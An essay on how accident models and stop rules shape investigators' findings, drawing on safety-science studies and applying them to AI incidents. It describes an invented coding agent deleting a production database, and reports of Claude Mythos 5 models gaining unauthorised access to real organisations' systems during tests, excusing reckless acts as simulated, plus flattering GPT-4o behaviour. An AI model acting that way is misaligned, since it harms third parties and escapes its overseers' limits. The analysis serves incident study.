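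Accident Evolution and Barrier (AEB) analysis produces a flow chart with one column for human systems and another for technical systems. The investigator fills the boxes with errors and malfunctions, then looks for barriers that could have interrupted the sequence between one box and the next. The chart leaves out whatever went right or went on as usual. Hollnagel and Speziali conclude that in practice the method can lead only to recommendations about strengthening barriers. Even good evidence about the buyers' preferences would have no place on the chart.

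An AI agent's misreading of its task resembles an operator's mistake when listed in the human column and a product defect when listed in the technical column. Readers would probably expect different remedies in each case, although the evidence would be the same.

### Three models of the deleted database

The table compares three investigators of the invented database case. One uses a simple linear model and builds an event chain, another uses a barrier model, which is a type of complex linear model, and the third uses a control model like STAMP.

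| Model | Questions the investigator asks | Causes the investigator reports | Factors that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | What happened just before the data disappeared? What led to that? Which event, if removed, would have prevented the loss? | The agent sent the command. It took the production database for a test copy. The two had similar names. | The untested backups; the vendor's training |
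| Barrier | Which defences stood between the agent and the data? Which failed, and which were missing? What had weakened them beforehand? | The agent had an administrator's permissions. The cloud provider deleted the data without a delay. The backups did not work. The firm had skipped its safety review. | The vendor's training; the buyers' incentives |
| Control | Which limits should have been in force? Who was responsible for each? What did those people know, and how would they have learned of a problem? | Nobody was clearly responsible for keeping the agent away from live data. Managers had no information about the state of the backups. The vendor rewarded finished tasks far more than checking. No law or standard required a person to confirm the deletion. | The similar names |

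The backups show that a model can affect how investigators interpret a fact as well as whether they include it. An investigator who builds an event chain may leave the backups out, because a test that nobody ran isn't an event in the sequence. An investigator with a barrier model would treat them as a failed defence and recommend repairing and testing them. An investigator with a control model would ask why the managers believed the data was safe, and would probably recommend regular reports to them on whether the firm can restore it.

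None of these omissions is inevitable. A thorough investigator with a chain model would probably ask why the firm couldn't restore the data, and one with a barrier model could count the agent's willingness to ask questions as a defence, which would lead them to examine the vendor's training. The case is invented, so it illustrates the principle but doesn't test it, because whoever invents an accident decides in advance which factors there are to find.

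The widest model is not always best, because the principle applies to wide models too. Young and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, criticised the way investigators had applied James Reason's Swiss cheese model. They drew on Reason's own suggestion in 2003 that the organisational approach might be reaching the point of diminishing returns for prevention, and that "perhaps we should revisit the individual". Almost every firm has a tight deadline or an overdue review somewhere, so an investigator who looks for latent conditions will nearly always find some. The investigator still has to show that each one made a difference to this accident.

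### Whether models bias the search or determine its result

People use "what you look for is what you find" to make two claims. The weak claim is that an accident model makes investigators more likely to notice and report some causes than others. The strong claim is that the model determines the findings, and the evidence only supplies the details.

Some accounts lean towards the strong claim. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong* describes causes as relative, and determining them as a social or psychological process rather than an objective or technical one. *One event three investigation* describes causes as "chosen and selected", typically by people with a mandate to produce authoritative accounts. But even this wording is compatible with the weak claim, because an investigator can choose a cause from a list that the evidence has already limited.

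Salo and Svenson (2003), in *Mental causal models of incidents communicated in licensee event reports*, offer some support for the weak claim. They analysed incident reports from Swedish nuclear power plants and found that different causal models were associated with different explanations and safety recommendations. However, the type of incident could partly determine the model, since a simple equipment fault may need only a single-cause explanation, while a more complicated incident may lead the writer to use a causal tree.

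The strong claim does not easily explain negative results. If the two databases in the invented case had had completely different names, an honest investigator could not have blamed a confusion of names, whatever model they used. A model can lead an investigator to look for a particular cause, but whether they find it still depends on what happened.

The strong claim also fits poorly with facts that come to light without anyone looking for them. The firm learns that its backups are useless as soon as it tries to restore the data. An investigator with a chain model then has to widen the explanation or knowingly leave out something important. Other factors are much easier to miss. The managers' belief that the backups worked may not appear in any document, and if nobody sent a report, there is no message to find. The strong claim is closest to the truth for factors like these, which an investigator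 is unlikely to discover without asking.

The history of investigation methods also counts against the strong claim. Most methods used in nuclear power when Hollnagel and Speziali wrote date from the 1960s, when engineers developed ways to analyse increasingly complex technology. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, safety specialists recognised that methods had to cover human factors as well as technology. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they added organisations. If technical models had fully determined what investigators could find, nobody would have had much reason to replace them.

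These changes were slow and incomplete. Hollnagel and Speziali note that a new method may focus on one striking feature of the accident that prompted it, as some did with rule violations after Chernobyl, and so replace one bias with another. Reiman and Rollenhagen are more pessimistic, arguing that even an accident has not always been enough to refute a theory of safety. They write that major accidents proved the underlying models of safety wrong, at least until people explained the accidents in hindsight as fitting an existing paradigm.

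An individual inquiry in which investigators had to go beyond their original model to explain the evidence would be a more direct test. Such inquiries are hard for outsiders to identify because a final report seldom records what its writers expected to find. If investigators began with an event chain and ended with a control explanation, their report could read as if they had been asking about control all along. An outsider would need their early drafts or working notes to tell the difference.

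The model also may not always come first. In a 1985 study for the US workplace safety regulator, Ludwig Benner rated 14 accident models and 17 investigation methods used by the country's government agencies. According to Hollnagel and Speziali, he began by assuming that an accident model drove every investigation programme, but found that this was wrong. In some cases the model had determined the method, in others the method had determined the model, and sometimes an established way of analysing accidents had determined both. This undermines the idea that investigators start with a theory and work down to a cause. It is less of a problem for the weak claim, because a method that people use out of habit can direct their attention just as effectively. Hollnagel and Speziali still maintain that the accidents a method can explain depend on its underlying model.

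Benner also proposed a way to limit the bias. One of his criteria for a good accident model was that investigators should describe objectively what happened before they attribute cause or fault. Separating the description from the explanation lets other people check the facts and try a different explanation. Hollnagel and Speziali would object that nobody can simply see what is there. Somebody still has to decide what to include in the description, and a list of events in the database case could easily leave out that nobody was watching the agent.

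*Towards an evaluation of accident investigation methods* argues that methods linked to a particular model give "fragmentary information" about an accident, and that a combination of models and methods could be a more reliable basis for analysis. This is an expectation, not an experimental result. It assumes that models only bias attention, so that using several should reveal more of the same accident. If models determined the findings, as the strong claim holds, combining them would produce several accounts with no way to choose between them.

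The instructions that methods such as HERA and AEB give their users about what to look for support the weak claim well, but they don't establish how large the bias is in practice. The strong claim goes too far as a general rule. Measuring the bias would require different people or different methods to analyse the same accident, which Hollnagel and Speziali describe as very unusual. They add that even then there is no obvious independent standard for deciding which findings are right.

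### The direction and depth of a search

A stop rule determines how far back an investigator follows a line of causes, while an accident model influences which lines the investigator follows. In the database case, an investigator with a barrier model could stop at the agent's permissions, continue to the skipped review, or go on to the manager's deadline, all of which are on the same line. Another investigator could start from the agent's guess and follow a different line just as far back, to the vendor's training.

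The two limits need different remedies. More time or money may be enough to extend an investigation that stopped too early, but more time does not necessarily help investigators whose model is too narrow. They may spend an extra month working out in more detail why the agent confused two names and still never ask about the backups.

A model can also affect how far back an investigator traces the causes. HFACS has no level beyond organisational influences, so an investigator who uses it may stop there even if there are further causes. People also learn from a model which explanations to regard as familiar, and Rasmussen thought familiarity was one of the conditions under which a search could end. Someone trained to look for barriers may accept "there was no confirmation step" as a complete explanation, while someone trained in STAMP would be more likely to ask whose job it was to require that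 step.

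## What happens when different people or methods analyse the same accident

If investigators find what their accident model leads them to look for, two investigators with different models should report different causes for the same accident. Comparisons that could test this were rare when Hollnagel and Speziali wrote in 2008, but researchers have since made more, often by reanalysing published reports of well-known accidents.

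### Three analyses of the Grayrigg derailment

On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg in north-west England. Points are movable rails that divert trains from one track to another, and metal stretcher bars hold them the right distance apart. All nine vehicles left the track, and one passenger died. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) concluded that the stretcher bars had failed one after another. A joint on one bar had given way, and too wide a gap between two rails had let passing wheels strike one of the rails. The local track manager had also forgotten to carry out an inspection five days before the derailment that should have revealed the damage.

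*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) analysed the derailment using STAMP, AcciMap and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's version of the Swiss cheese model (the ATSB model). Rasmussen developed AcciMap to chart the decisions and events behind an accident on six levels, from equipment and surroundings up to national government. Underwood did the ATSB and STAMP analyses, and Waterson the AcciMap. Both worked from the RAIB's published report, marking the passages they needed for each method and turning them into diagrams.

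All three analyses included the gradual failure of the stretcher bars, the missed inspection, and weaknesses in how Network Rail, the company responsible for the tracks, managed maintenance. The Swiss cheese model led the analyst to problems in the company's management, as the other two methods did, although critics say the model reduces accidents to a simple sequence.

The analyses differed most clearly on feedback. Only the STAMP analysis set out what information reached each part of the system, including the managers, and what information was missing. The other two charts showed poor management decisions, but not whether the managers had lacked the information to make better ones. The STAMP analysis also took about twice as long as either of the others.

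Underwood's use of the ATSB model counts against the strong claim that a model determines the findings. The official model goes no higher than the organisation, but the RAIB had examined the railway regulator, so Underwood added a level for it, as ATSB investigators had done in earlier cases. He widened the model to fit the evidence, although the regulator turned out to have had little effect on Network Rail's maintenance.

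Neither analyst could go further back than the RAIB had. The top level of the AcciMap stayed empty because the report contained nothing about national government. STAMP users are supposed to work out how controls changed over time, but Underwood could not tell from the report whether Network Rail's reorganisations since 2002 had made an accident more likely. Someone using STAMP in the original investigation could have asked for the documents, although Underwood and Waterson point out that the RAIB may not have had the resources, or the evidence may not have existed. People who start from the same report inherit its stop rule, so such comparisons probably make methods look more alike than they would in a live investigation.

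The two researchers also discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, which may have removed further differences. But some of the remaining differences may have nothing to do with the methods. If the AcciMap differs from the other two analyses, the reason could be either the method or the analyst, Waterson. The researchers acknowledge that ideally each of them would have applied all three methods independently.

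### Other comparisons of methods

*Systems-based accident analysis methods* (Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter, 2012) compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on an accident in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned during a guided walk. A separate analyst used each method, and the results differed significantly. The paper recommended a modified AcciMap with a ready-made list of failure types specific to the activity.

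Using a separate analyst for each method stops one analysis from influencing the next, but it makes the effect of the method even harder to isolate. Suppose the analyst using HFACS found more supervision problems than the analyst using STAMP. The method could explain the difference, because HFACS has a level for unsafe supervision. But the HFACS analyst might also have worked as a supervisor and been more likely to notice such problems. With only one analyst per method, there is no way to separate the two explanations.

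In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the March 2018 collision in Arizona in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. These included older techniques such as fault trees, which break an accident down into combinations of component failures. The researchers rated AcciMap best overall. Only AcciMap and STAMP covered every level from equipment to government.

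Some of this success came from the choice of criteria. One set consisted of seven principles from Rasmussen's work on accidents, and AcciMap, which comes from the same work, satisfied six of them, which Stanton and colleagues say is perhaps unsurprising. Evaluators also need a model of accidents, and it will favour methods that share its assumptions. The ratings also cover only what each method guides an analyst to include, not whether including it would be right.

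Underwood and Waterson conclude from several earlier comparisons with fault trees and event sequences that systemic methods give a "deeper" understanding. *Through a different lens* (2012) similarly refers to "more exhaustive insight", after applying AcciMap, STAMP and a third method to a level-crossing crash that killed eleven train passengers at Kerang, Australia. Here too, researchers can seldom check from a published report whether the extra causes these methods identify made a difference.

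### Whether people using the same method agree

A difference between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis is weak evidence that the methods differ if two people using STAMP would disagree just as much. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) measured disagreement between people using the same method. Its 30 participants worked in safety or human factors, and they used AcciMap, STAMP-CAST (the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident) and AcciNet, a newer method that connects causes to a network of tasks. The accident was again the Uber collision.

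At a one-day workshop, the participants learned each method, practised on a ferry disaster, and then had an hour to analyse the Uber case alone under exam conditions. They repeated all of this four weeks later. The researchers supplied the contributory factors (37 for AcciMap, 17 for STAMP-CAST and 35 for AcciNet), so participants didn't have to identify any themselves. With AcciMap, participants placed each factor on one of eight levels and drew links between the factors. With the other two methods, they assigned each factor to a part of the system and then classified it.

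To compare two analyses, the researchers counted the choices that appeared in both (hits, H), only in the second (misses, M), only in the first (false alarms, FA) and in neither (correct rejections, CR). The hit rate is H / (H + M), the share of the second analysis that also appeared in the first. A correlation coefficient combines all four counts:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

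It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. The researchers required at least 0.8 on either measure.

| Measure | AcciMap | STAMP-CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, same person four weeks apart | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Hit rate, different people | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Correlation, same person four weeks apart | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Correlation, different people | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

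The figures for the same person are means for all 30 participants, and those for different people are medians from 90 comparisons per method among ten of the more experienced participants. No method came close to 0.8, but STAMP-CAST produced clearly more agreement between people than the other two.

The totals combine two AcciMap tasks, and people agreed much more on where to place factors than on how to link them. Two people typically placed 57% of the factors (about 21 of the 37) on the same level, whereas random placement over the eight levels would have produced agreement on about five. But when one person drew a link between two factors, the other had drawn the same link only 27% of the time. Even the same person, four weeks later, repeated only 36% of the links on average. This matters for stop rules because investigators follow links when they trace one cause back to an earlier one,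 so people who agree on what went wrong and where in the organisation it belongs can still trace it back along different paths.

The scores also suggest that much of the disagreement did not come from stable differences in how people see accidents. If it had, people would have agreed with themselves much more than with others. That was true to some extent with AcciMap, so personal outlook may play a larger part there, but it was not true with STAMP-CAST. The comparison is rough because the figures for different people come from a smaller and more experienced group after a second round of training.

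The experiment could have made agreement look better or worse than it is in practice. The researchers supplied the factors, which removed the stage at which investigators decide what to look for, so real investigations would probably differ more. They also gave the STAMP-CAST users a finished diagram of the control structure, which users normally have to draw themselves. But an hour is very short, and most participants were new to the methods. Only two of the 30 rated their expertise in STAMP-CAST as medium or high before the training, and practised users might be more consistent.

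The same paper summarises two smaller studies in which analysts did have to identify the causes. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Analysts using STAMP-CAST agreed on 65% of causal factors, and those using AcciMap agreed on 38%. The overlap between methods was as low as 8%. This is the most direct evidence that the method matters more than the analyst, but it comes from four analyses of one accident. Some of the gap may also come from wording, since a STAMP user might write "the regulator received no reports of overloading" where an AcciMap user would write "overloading".

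In the other study, Igene, Johnson and Long (2022) had three teams analyse a healthcare case with AcciMap. The teams drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. They agreed more about the people and processes closest to the event than about the organisation above them. Two users of the same method could therefore disagree about organisational causes even if they share an accident model.

Two investigators can agree and both be wrong, as when neither asks about the backups in the database case. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues therefore compared newly trained users' analyses with those of experts, and the correlations were again weak to moderate. They concluded that researchers still have to show that systemic methods work before anyone can use them with confidence. Expert analyses are themselves an imperfect standard, because experts in a method may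 share its blind spots.

### What profession and purpose add

In *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses*, Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson argue that conclusions depend on the analyst's professional training and on the purpose of the analysis. Their example is a hospital accident in which three patients died during dialysis. The legal analysis attributed the deaths to errors by the chief nurse, who was the only person convicted and received a conditional prison sentence.

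The case shows how a legal inquiry can end at one person, but it is weak evidence about the effect of training. A criminal court has to decide whether somebody committed an offence, so it would probably have ended at a person even if engineers had sat as judges. To separate the effect of training from that of purpose, Svenson and colleagues would have needed lawyers who analysed the accident to prevent another, or engineers who analysed it to assign guilt. *One event three investigation* raises a similar problem. Its hypothesis is that bodies with different public functions will construct different causes for the same healthcare event. Such bodies usually also differ in their staff and legal powers, so a difference in their findings could have several explanations.

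Investigators hold different beliefs before they start an investigation. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* reports a questionnaire survey of 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. They differed in how far they regarded the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. Many might be right about their own field, since the room for human mistakes is different when a nurse gives an injection than when an automatic valve operates in a reactor. The survey covered beliefs about accidents in general, and investigators would have to analyse the same accident to show whether those beliefs change what they find.

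### Three boards and 35 railway reports

*Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) gives a fuller account of the Scandinavian comparison described in *Learning from accident investigations*. Cedergren and Petersen read the analysis sections of 35 railway accident reports sentence by sentence, marked each statement of a cause, and sorted the causes by level. They then interviewed two representatives from each of the three national boards, which they call A, B and C.

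| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal investigation method | Yes | Yes | None in particular |
| Reports studied | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Average pages per report | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Equipment, physical processes and staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Company and management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Regulators, associations and government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

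The boards reported very different numbers of causes but distributed them across levels in similar proportions. Because this was true even of Board C, which used no formal method, Cedergren and Petersen concluded that formal methods had a limited effect on which levels received most attention. About three-quarters of the causes in all three countries were deviations or deficiencies, which fits Rasmussen's view that analysts look for abnormal events.

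The categories may partly explain the high share for equipment and staff. An investigator using the evenly balanced MTO method would still put about two-thirds of the causes in this group, because it covers both people and technology. The much smaller share for regulators and governments is more striking, although regulators may have played only a small part in many of these accidents.

Cedergren and Petersen attribute the pattern to investigators' tendency to focus on their own areas of expertise. Most of the investigators had worked in technical or operational jobs, such as train driving or maintenance, and none of the boards had specialists in regulation or government. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it well because all three boards employed similar people. Investigators also examine broken equipment and the actions of staff first because these are at the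 scene.

The table even gives some evidence against a large effect of expertise. Boards A and B could draw on specialists shared across different kinds of transport, and Board C could not. If the similar proportions show that formal methods made little difference, they suggest the same about access to these specialists. The specialists may have joined too few investigations to change the totals, since none of the boards routinely used experts in human factors or psychology.

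Unlike the Grayrigg and Sewol studies, this one used the boards' own investigations, so each board had chosen which evidence to collect. The drawback is that the boards investigated different accidents. Even counting the causes required judgement. When a second person repeated the coding for about a third of the reports, the two coders overlapped on 80% of the passages they marked as causes, though they almost always agreed on the level.

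### How large the effect is

The Sewol results show a very large effect of method and the Scandinavian results show hardly any, but the two measure different things. The Sewol figure of 8% is the share of specific causes that appeared under both methods. The Scandinavian percentages show only how causes were spread over broad levels. Two investigators could name entirely different causes and still each put 70% of them at the level of equipment and staff.

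The evidence supports a moderate effect of analyst and method on the details of an investigation. Analysts usually identify the same physical failure and last human actions, particularly when they work from one report. They differ more about organisational causes, missing information and the links between factors. Some of these differences come from the method, such as the feedback that only the STAMP analysis of Grayrigg recorded, and some come from inconsistency that appears even when one person repeats an analysis. None of the studies reliably measures how much of the difference comes from the method. The evidence that professional training changes findings is weaker still, because none of these studies compared people from different professions analysing the same accident for the same purpose.

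### What a clean experiment would need

A better experiment would assign investigators to methods at random, with several people from each profession using each method. They would work separately, with the same purpose and the same amount of time. Each person would analyse several accidents, because a method might suit one accident unusually well. Judges would translate the findings into common terms before counting them, without knowing which method each investigator had used, so that differences in wording were not counted as differences in causes.

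The accidents should happen in a test system that the researchers can rerun. If an investigator names a cause, the researchers can remove it and see whether the loss still occurs. This check would supply part of the independent standard that Hollnagel and Speziali thought was missing, at least for technical causes. It would work less well for causes such as a manager's deadline or a gap in the law, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

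Some investigators should also have to request their evidence. In a test version of the database case, they would start with only the agent's commands and could then ask for access logs, backup records, emails or interviews. Others, chosen at random, would receive the whole file at the start. If the weak claim is right, investigators with a chain model would ask for the backup records less often than those with a barrier model, but most would report the useless backups once they had the records. If the strong claim is right, they would leave the backups out even when they had the records.

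Such an experiment would take a lot of participants' time. The Scandinavian boards aim to finish an investigation within twelve months. The 2023 study required only two days from each person, but it ended with complete data from just 30 of the 43 people who came to the first workshop. Researchers would have to shorten each investigation to a few days, and that time limit would itself act as a stop rule.

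## Why reported causes tend to be those with a known remedy

Most of the people in those comparisons worked from a published report or a ready-made list of factors, and nobody was going to act on what they wrote. Organisations expect working investigators to recommend changes that somebody can pay for and carry out. This can affect which causes investigators report as well as what they recommend, because readers can't act on a report that ends with a cause nobody can fix.

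### What 22 investigators said about their work

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). They wanted to find out what leads investigations towards or away from the ideal of "what you find is what you fix", in which investigators identify causes first and then choose remedies. Earlier researchers had blamed departures from this ideal on mental biases and politics, but most of the influences mentioned in the interviews looked organisational.

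Six of the investigators worked in healthcare, four in road traffic, and three each in railways, shipping, nuclear power and the national workplace safety regulator, judging by the breakdown in Lundberg and colleagues' later project report.

Some of the constraints they described limit what an investigator can find out. According to Ben Hutchinson's summary of the paper, investigators may know too little about the work, run out of time or money, or have trouble reaching people outside their own company. Managers did not always welcome criticism, which made it harder to examine their part in an accident.

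The investigators also gave their stop rules. They ended an analysis when:

- they had ticked off all the facts
- they could describe the event chain
- they had detailed the factors three steps up from the event
- they had identified about five things to fix

An investigator can tick off only the facts on the list, so satisfying the first two rules doesn't show that the investigation is complete. The third rule sets a fixed depth, so the result depends on how finely the investigator divides the steps. In the database case, going three steps back from the loss leads to the agent's permissions, but an investigator who split the agent's mistake into several smaller steps would still be at the mistake. The fourth rule counts remedies rather than causes, so an investigator who follows it could stop with five easy fixes while a more important cause lies one step further back.

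No investigator mentioned poor methods as a constraint. Their methods may have been good enough, or they may have found it hard to see the limits of methods they use every day, and interviews can't show which. Lundberg and colleagues argue that better methods are unlikely to remove most of the constraints. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson later developed discussion cards to help investigators at a Swedish air traffic control provider identify such blind spots in their own practice.

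### Preventable causes

A preventable cause is one for which the organisation already has a remedy available. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues report that many investigations stopped at preventable causes, for which investigators could find remedies that were practical at the time. Their interviews with 22 people can't establish how common this is, but they do show that working investigators recognise the habit.

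In Rasmussen's account, an analyst who wants to improve a system traces causes back until they find one with a known cure. Some of what Hutchinson reports from the interviews is closer to the reverse, with the remedy determining which causes are chosen. Investigators might pick out the factors they knew how to remedy, or write a report that supported changes the organisation was already considering.

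The available remedies depend on who investigates. At workshops in 2010, investigators told Lundberg and colleagues about late passengers in the Stockholm area who opened unlocked train doors and jumped aboard while the trains were moving. One cause was a European rule that doors with a handle and an outside step must stay unlocked. The train operator, which could not change this rule, started closing the doors 30 seconds before departure, but staff still had to slow the trains or pull people aboard.

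Hutchinson reports that Lundberg and colleagues, in their 2010 paper, suggest it may be pragmatically rational to consider the constraints and choose a reasonable fix in this way. They end by warning "against believing in the rationality – but not the sensibility" of investigations. A tested remedy is often safer than a new one, and some of the investigators recognised that a new measure can introduce its own risks. In the database case, the firm should narrow the agent's permissions today, whatever it later learns about how the vendor trained the agent.

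Lundberg and colleagues think that favoring causes with known remedies loses the wider picture, which matters most when people use many reports together to learn why accidents happen. Suppose 200 firms lose data through coding agents, and each names excessive permissions as the cause because that is what it can fix. A count of causes would show 200 permission failures and no training failures, even if the same tendency in one vendor's model had contributed to every loss. People would then have little reason to look for a remedy for that tendency, so later reports would probably leave it out too. Lundberg and colleagues also think that a preference for known remedies may make people reluctant to try more complicated strategies that could solve the problem.

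### Resistance to recommendations

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), in *Strategies for dealing with resistance to recommendations from accident investigations*, analysed 25 interviews from seven fields to see how investigators respond when organisations resist their recommendations. Twenty-two of the interviews appear to be the ones used in the 2010 paper, and the other three came from the seventh field, air traffic control. The two papers therefore support each other less than two separate surveys would.

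Lundberg and colleagues describe in the project report four types of resistance that the investigators met. Organisations objected to the cost, did not want to follow rules or laws, demanded a strong justification for each change, or did not consider safety very important. The investigators had ways of dealing with each type but did not explicitly discuss them as strategies, so the researchers pieced them together from descriptions of everyday work.

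If an organisation rejects every proposal about management, the changes it makes will address only people and technology, even if the investigator examined all three equally carefully. An investigator who expects this rejection also has less reason to gather evidence on management in the next investigation.

Investigators are also less likely to report vague causes, because the remedy is unclear. One shipping investigator asked how anyone would know what to do if told to improve the "safety culture" when nobody had defined the term. An AI developer told that "the model needs better judgement" would have the same difficulty, but would know how to act on "close the network connection".

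Even an accepted recommendation may not be carried out. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, examined official feedback on 105 recommendations to the Swedish railway sector. The feedback described practically all of them as "considered", which did not necessarily mean that anyone planned to act. After interviewing 14 people from the investigation board, the safety authority and railway organisations, Cedergren attributed part of the difficulty of implementing recommendations to a trade-off in the scope of investigations between detailed local factors and broad ones.

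### A prediction about AI developers

These studies suggest that if AI developers stop at preventable causes, the reports they publish on their own failures should usually attribute them to configuration, even when the model's tendencies also contributed. A developer can quickly correct configuration, such as a permission, a network setting or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message). A tendency the model acquired in training is much harder to correct, because the developer may not know what produced it or how to remove it without changing other behaviour.

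A report that stops at a wrong setting doesn't confirm the prediction by itself, since that setting may be the whole explanation. Better evidence comes from cases in which a later inquiry goes further or a developer blames training from the start.

xAI's account of its chatbot Grok fits the prediction. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and had circumvented the company's review process. It promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. The statement did not identify who had made the change or explain how one person could get round the review.

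This is weak support, though. The prompt explains the behaviour well, and developers deliberately train models to follow system prompts, so the model may have had no faulty tendency to find. If xAI stopped too early, it was probably in looking for organisational causes, since it said little in its statement about why the review was so easy to avoid.

OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, also from 2025, does not fit this pattern. In April, the company released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI attributed the problem to training. It believed several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. (A reward signal is the score that determines which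 responses training strengthens.) OpenAI also admitted that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, because other tests and a trial with users looked good.

OpenAI had a ready remedy because it could restore the previous version of the model within days. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release. It did not establish how much each training change had contributed, and did not need to in order to restore the old version. So the case contradicts the prediction about configuration but fits the broader idea that a search for causes ends where a remedy is available.

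### Anthropic's three accounts

The third case is more informative because the developer published its explanation three times in six weeks. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, checked 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached the company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

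On 30 July, Anthropic named a misconfiguration as the cause. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the partner's test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and test set-up around a model, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. Most of the remedies matched this judgement: more secure test environments, continuous monitoring and stricter checks on vendors.

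Even this first account covered more than configuration. One of the models, Mythos 5, had gone to great lengths to publish a harmful software package, and Anthropic called this less than ideal behaviour that it would address through training. But the account did not explain how Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner had arisen, and it relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning to conclude that they had believed the targets were part of the exercise.

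The second account, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), followed on 31 August and went further on both the organisation and the model. The company acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. It had begun a company-wide security drive in April but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It also now named two alignment failures in the model, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

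In September, Anthropic revised its July reading, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet. The edits did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This counts against the July explanation, because a model that had simply been misled should have become more cautious as the evidence became clearer.

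Anthropic says it made the earlier mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Another event may have made the configuration explanation harder to maintain. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistakenly open connection could not explain what happened. Anthropic doesn't say whether this incident changed its mind.

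### How far Anthropic traced the training

The September assessment also looks for causes in training. One is a decision Anthropic made before releasing Mythos 5. The company had built a few training tasks to teach appropriate limits, including some that were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them but with penalties for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the range of normal variation, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic expected users to agree and chose it.

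The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the tasks was a mistake. The decision resembles the sixth and seventh factors in the database case, in which the vendor gave the model little reward for stopping to check because buyers preferred fewer interruptions. Anthropic's analysis therefore traces the cause beyond configuration to a judgement about what customers wanted.

But this cause, too, has a known remedy. Anthropic trained another version from a midpoint in Mythos 5's training with more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. The result is good evidence that the tasks help, but weaker evidence about where the tendency came from, because adding something can fix a problem that its absence didn't cause.

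Anthropic could not find a definitive origin for the tendency. It suspected flawed training tasks, such as those a model can complete only by cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model attacked systems outside its test environment. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Mythos 5.

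The training records gave mixed support. Anthropic found milder biased reasoning in the training of several models, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the tasks but still does not fully understand why the behaviour was so severe in Mythos 5.

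That admission is the clearest exception to the prediction. Anthropic could have presented the last cause it knew how to fix as the origin of the incidents, but it reported a gap instead. However, it had several weeks between the first account and the third, and it had already announced an outside review. The case therefore doesn't show what a developer would publish if it had less time or expected less scrutiny.

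Only xAI's account ended mainly at configuration. All three developers named at least one cause they could fix quickly, but this broader pattern is hard to disprove because a company that publishes a failure will nearly always announce some fixes. The three cases are also well known, and the developers chose to explain them in public. A fair test would need a full set of internal reports, including those on incidents that never became public, and a way to check whether the investigators had missed a deeper cause.

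### METR's inquiry

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the incidents. Under the terms Anthropic announced in September 2026, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. It also covers a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered later and has examined in less depth.

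METR had set out its own view of such inquiries in July. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and which safeguards were active. By answering these questions, investigators would examine both the configuration and the model.

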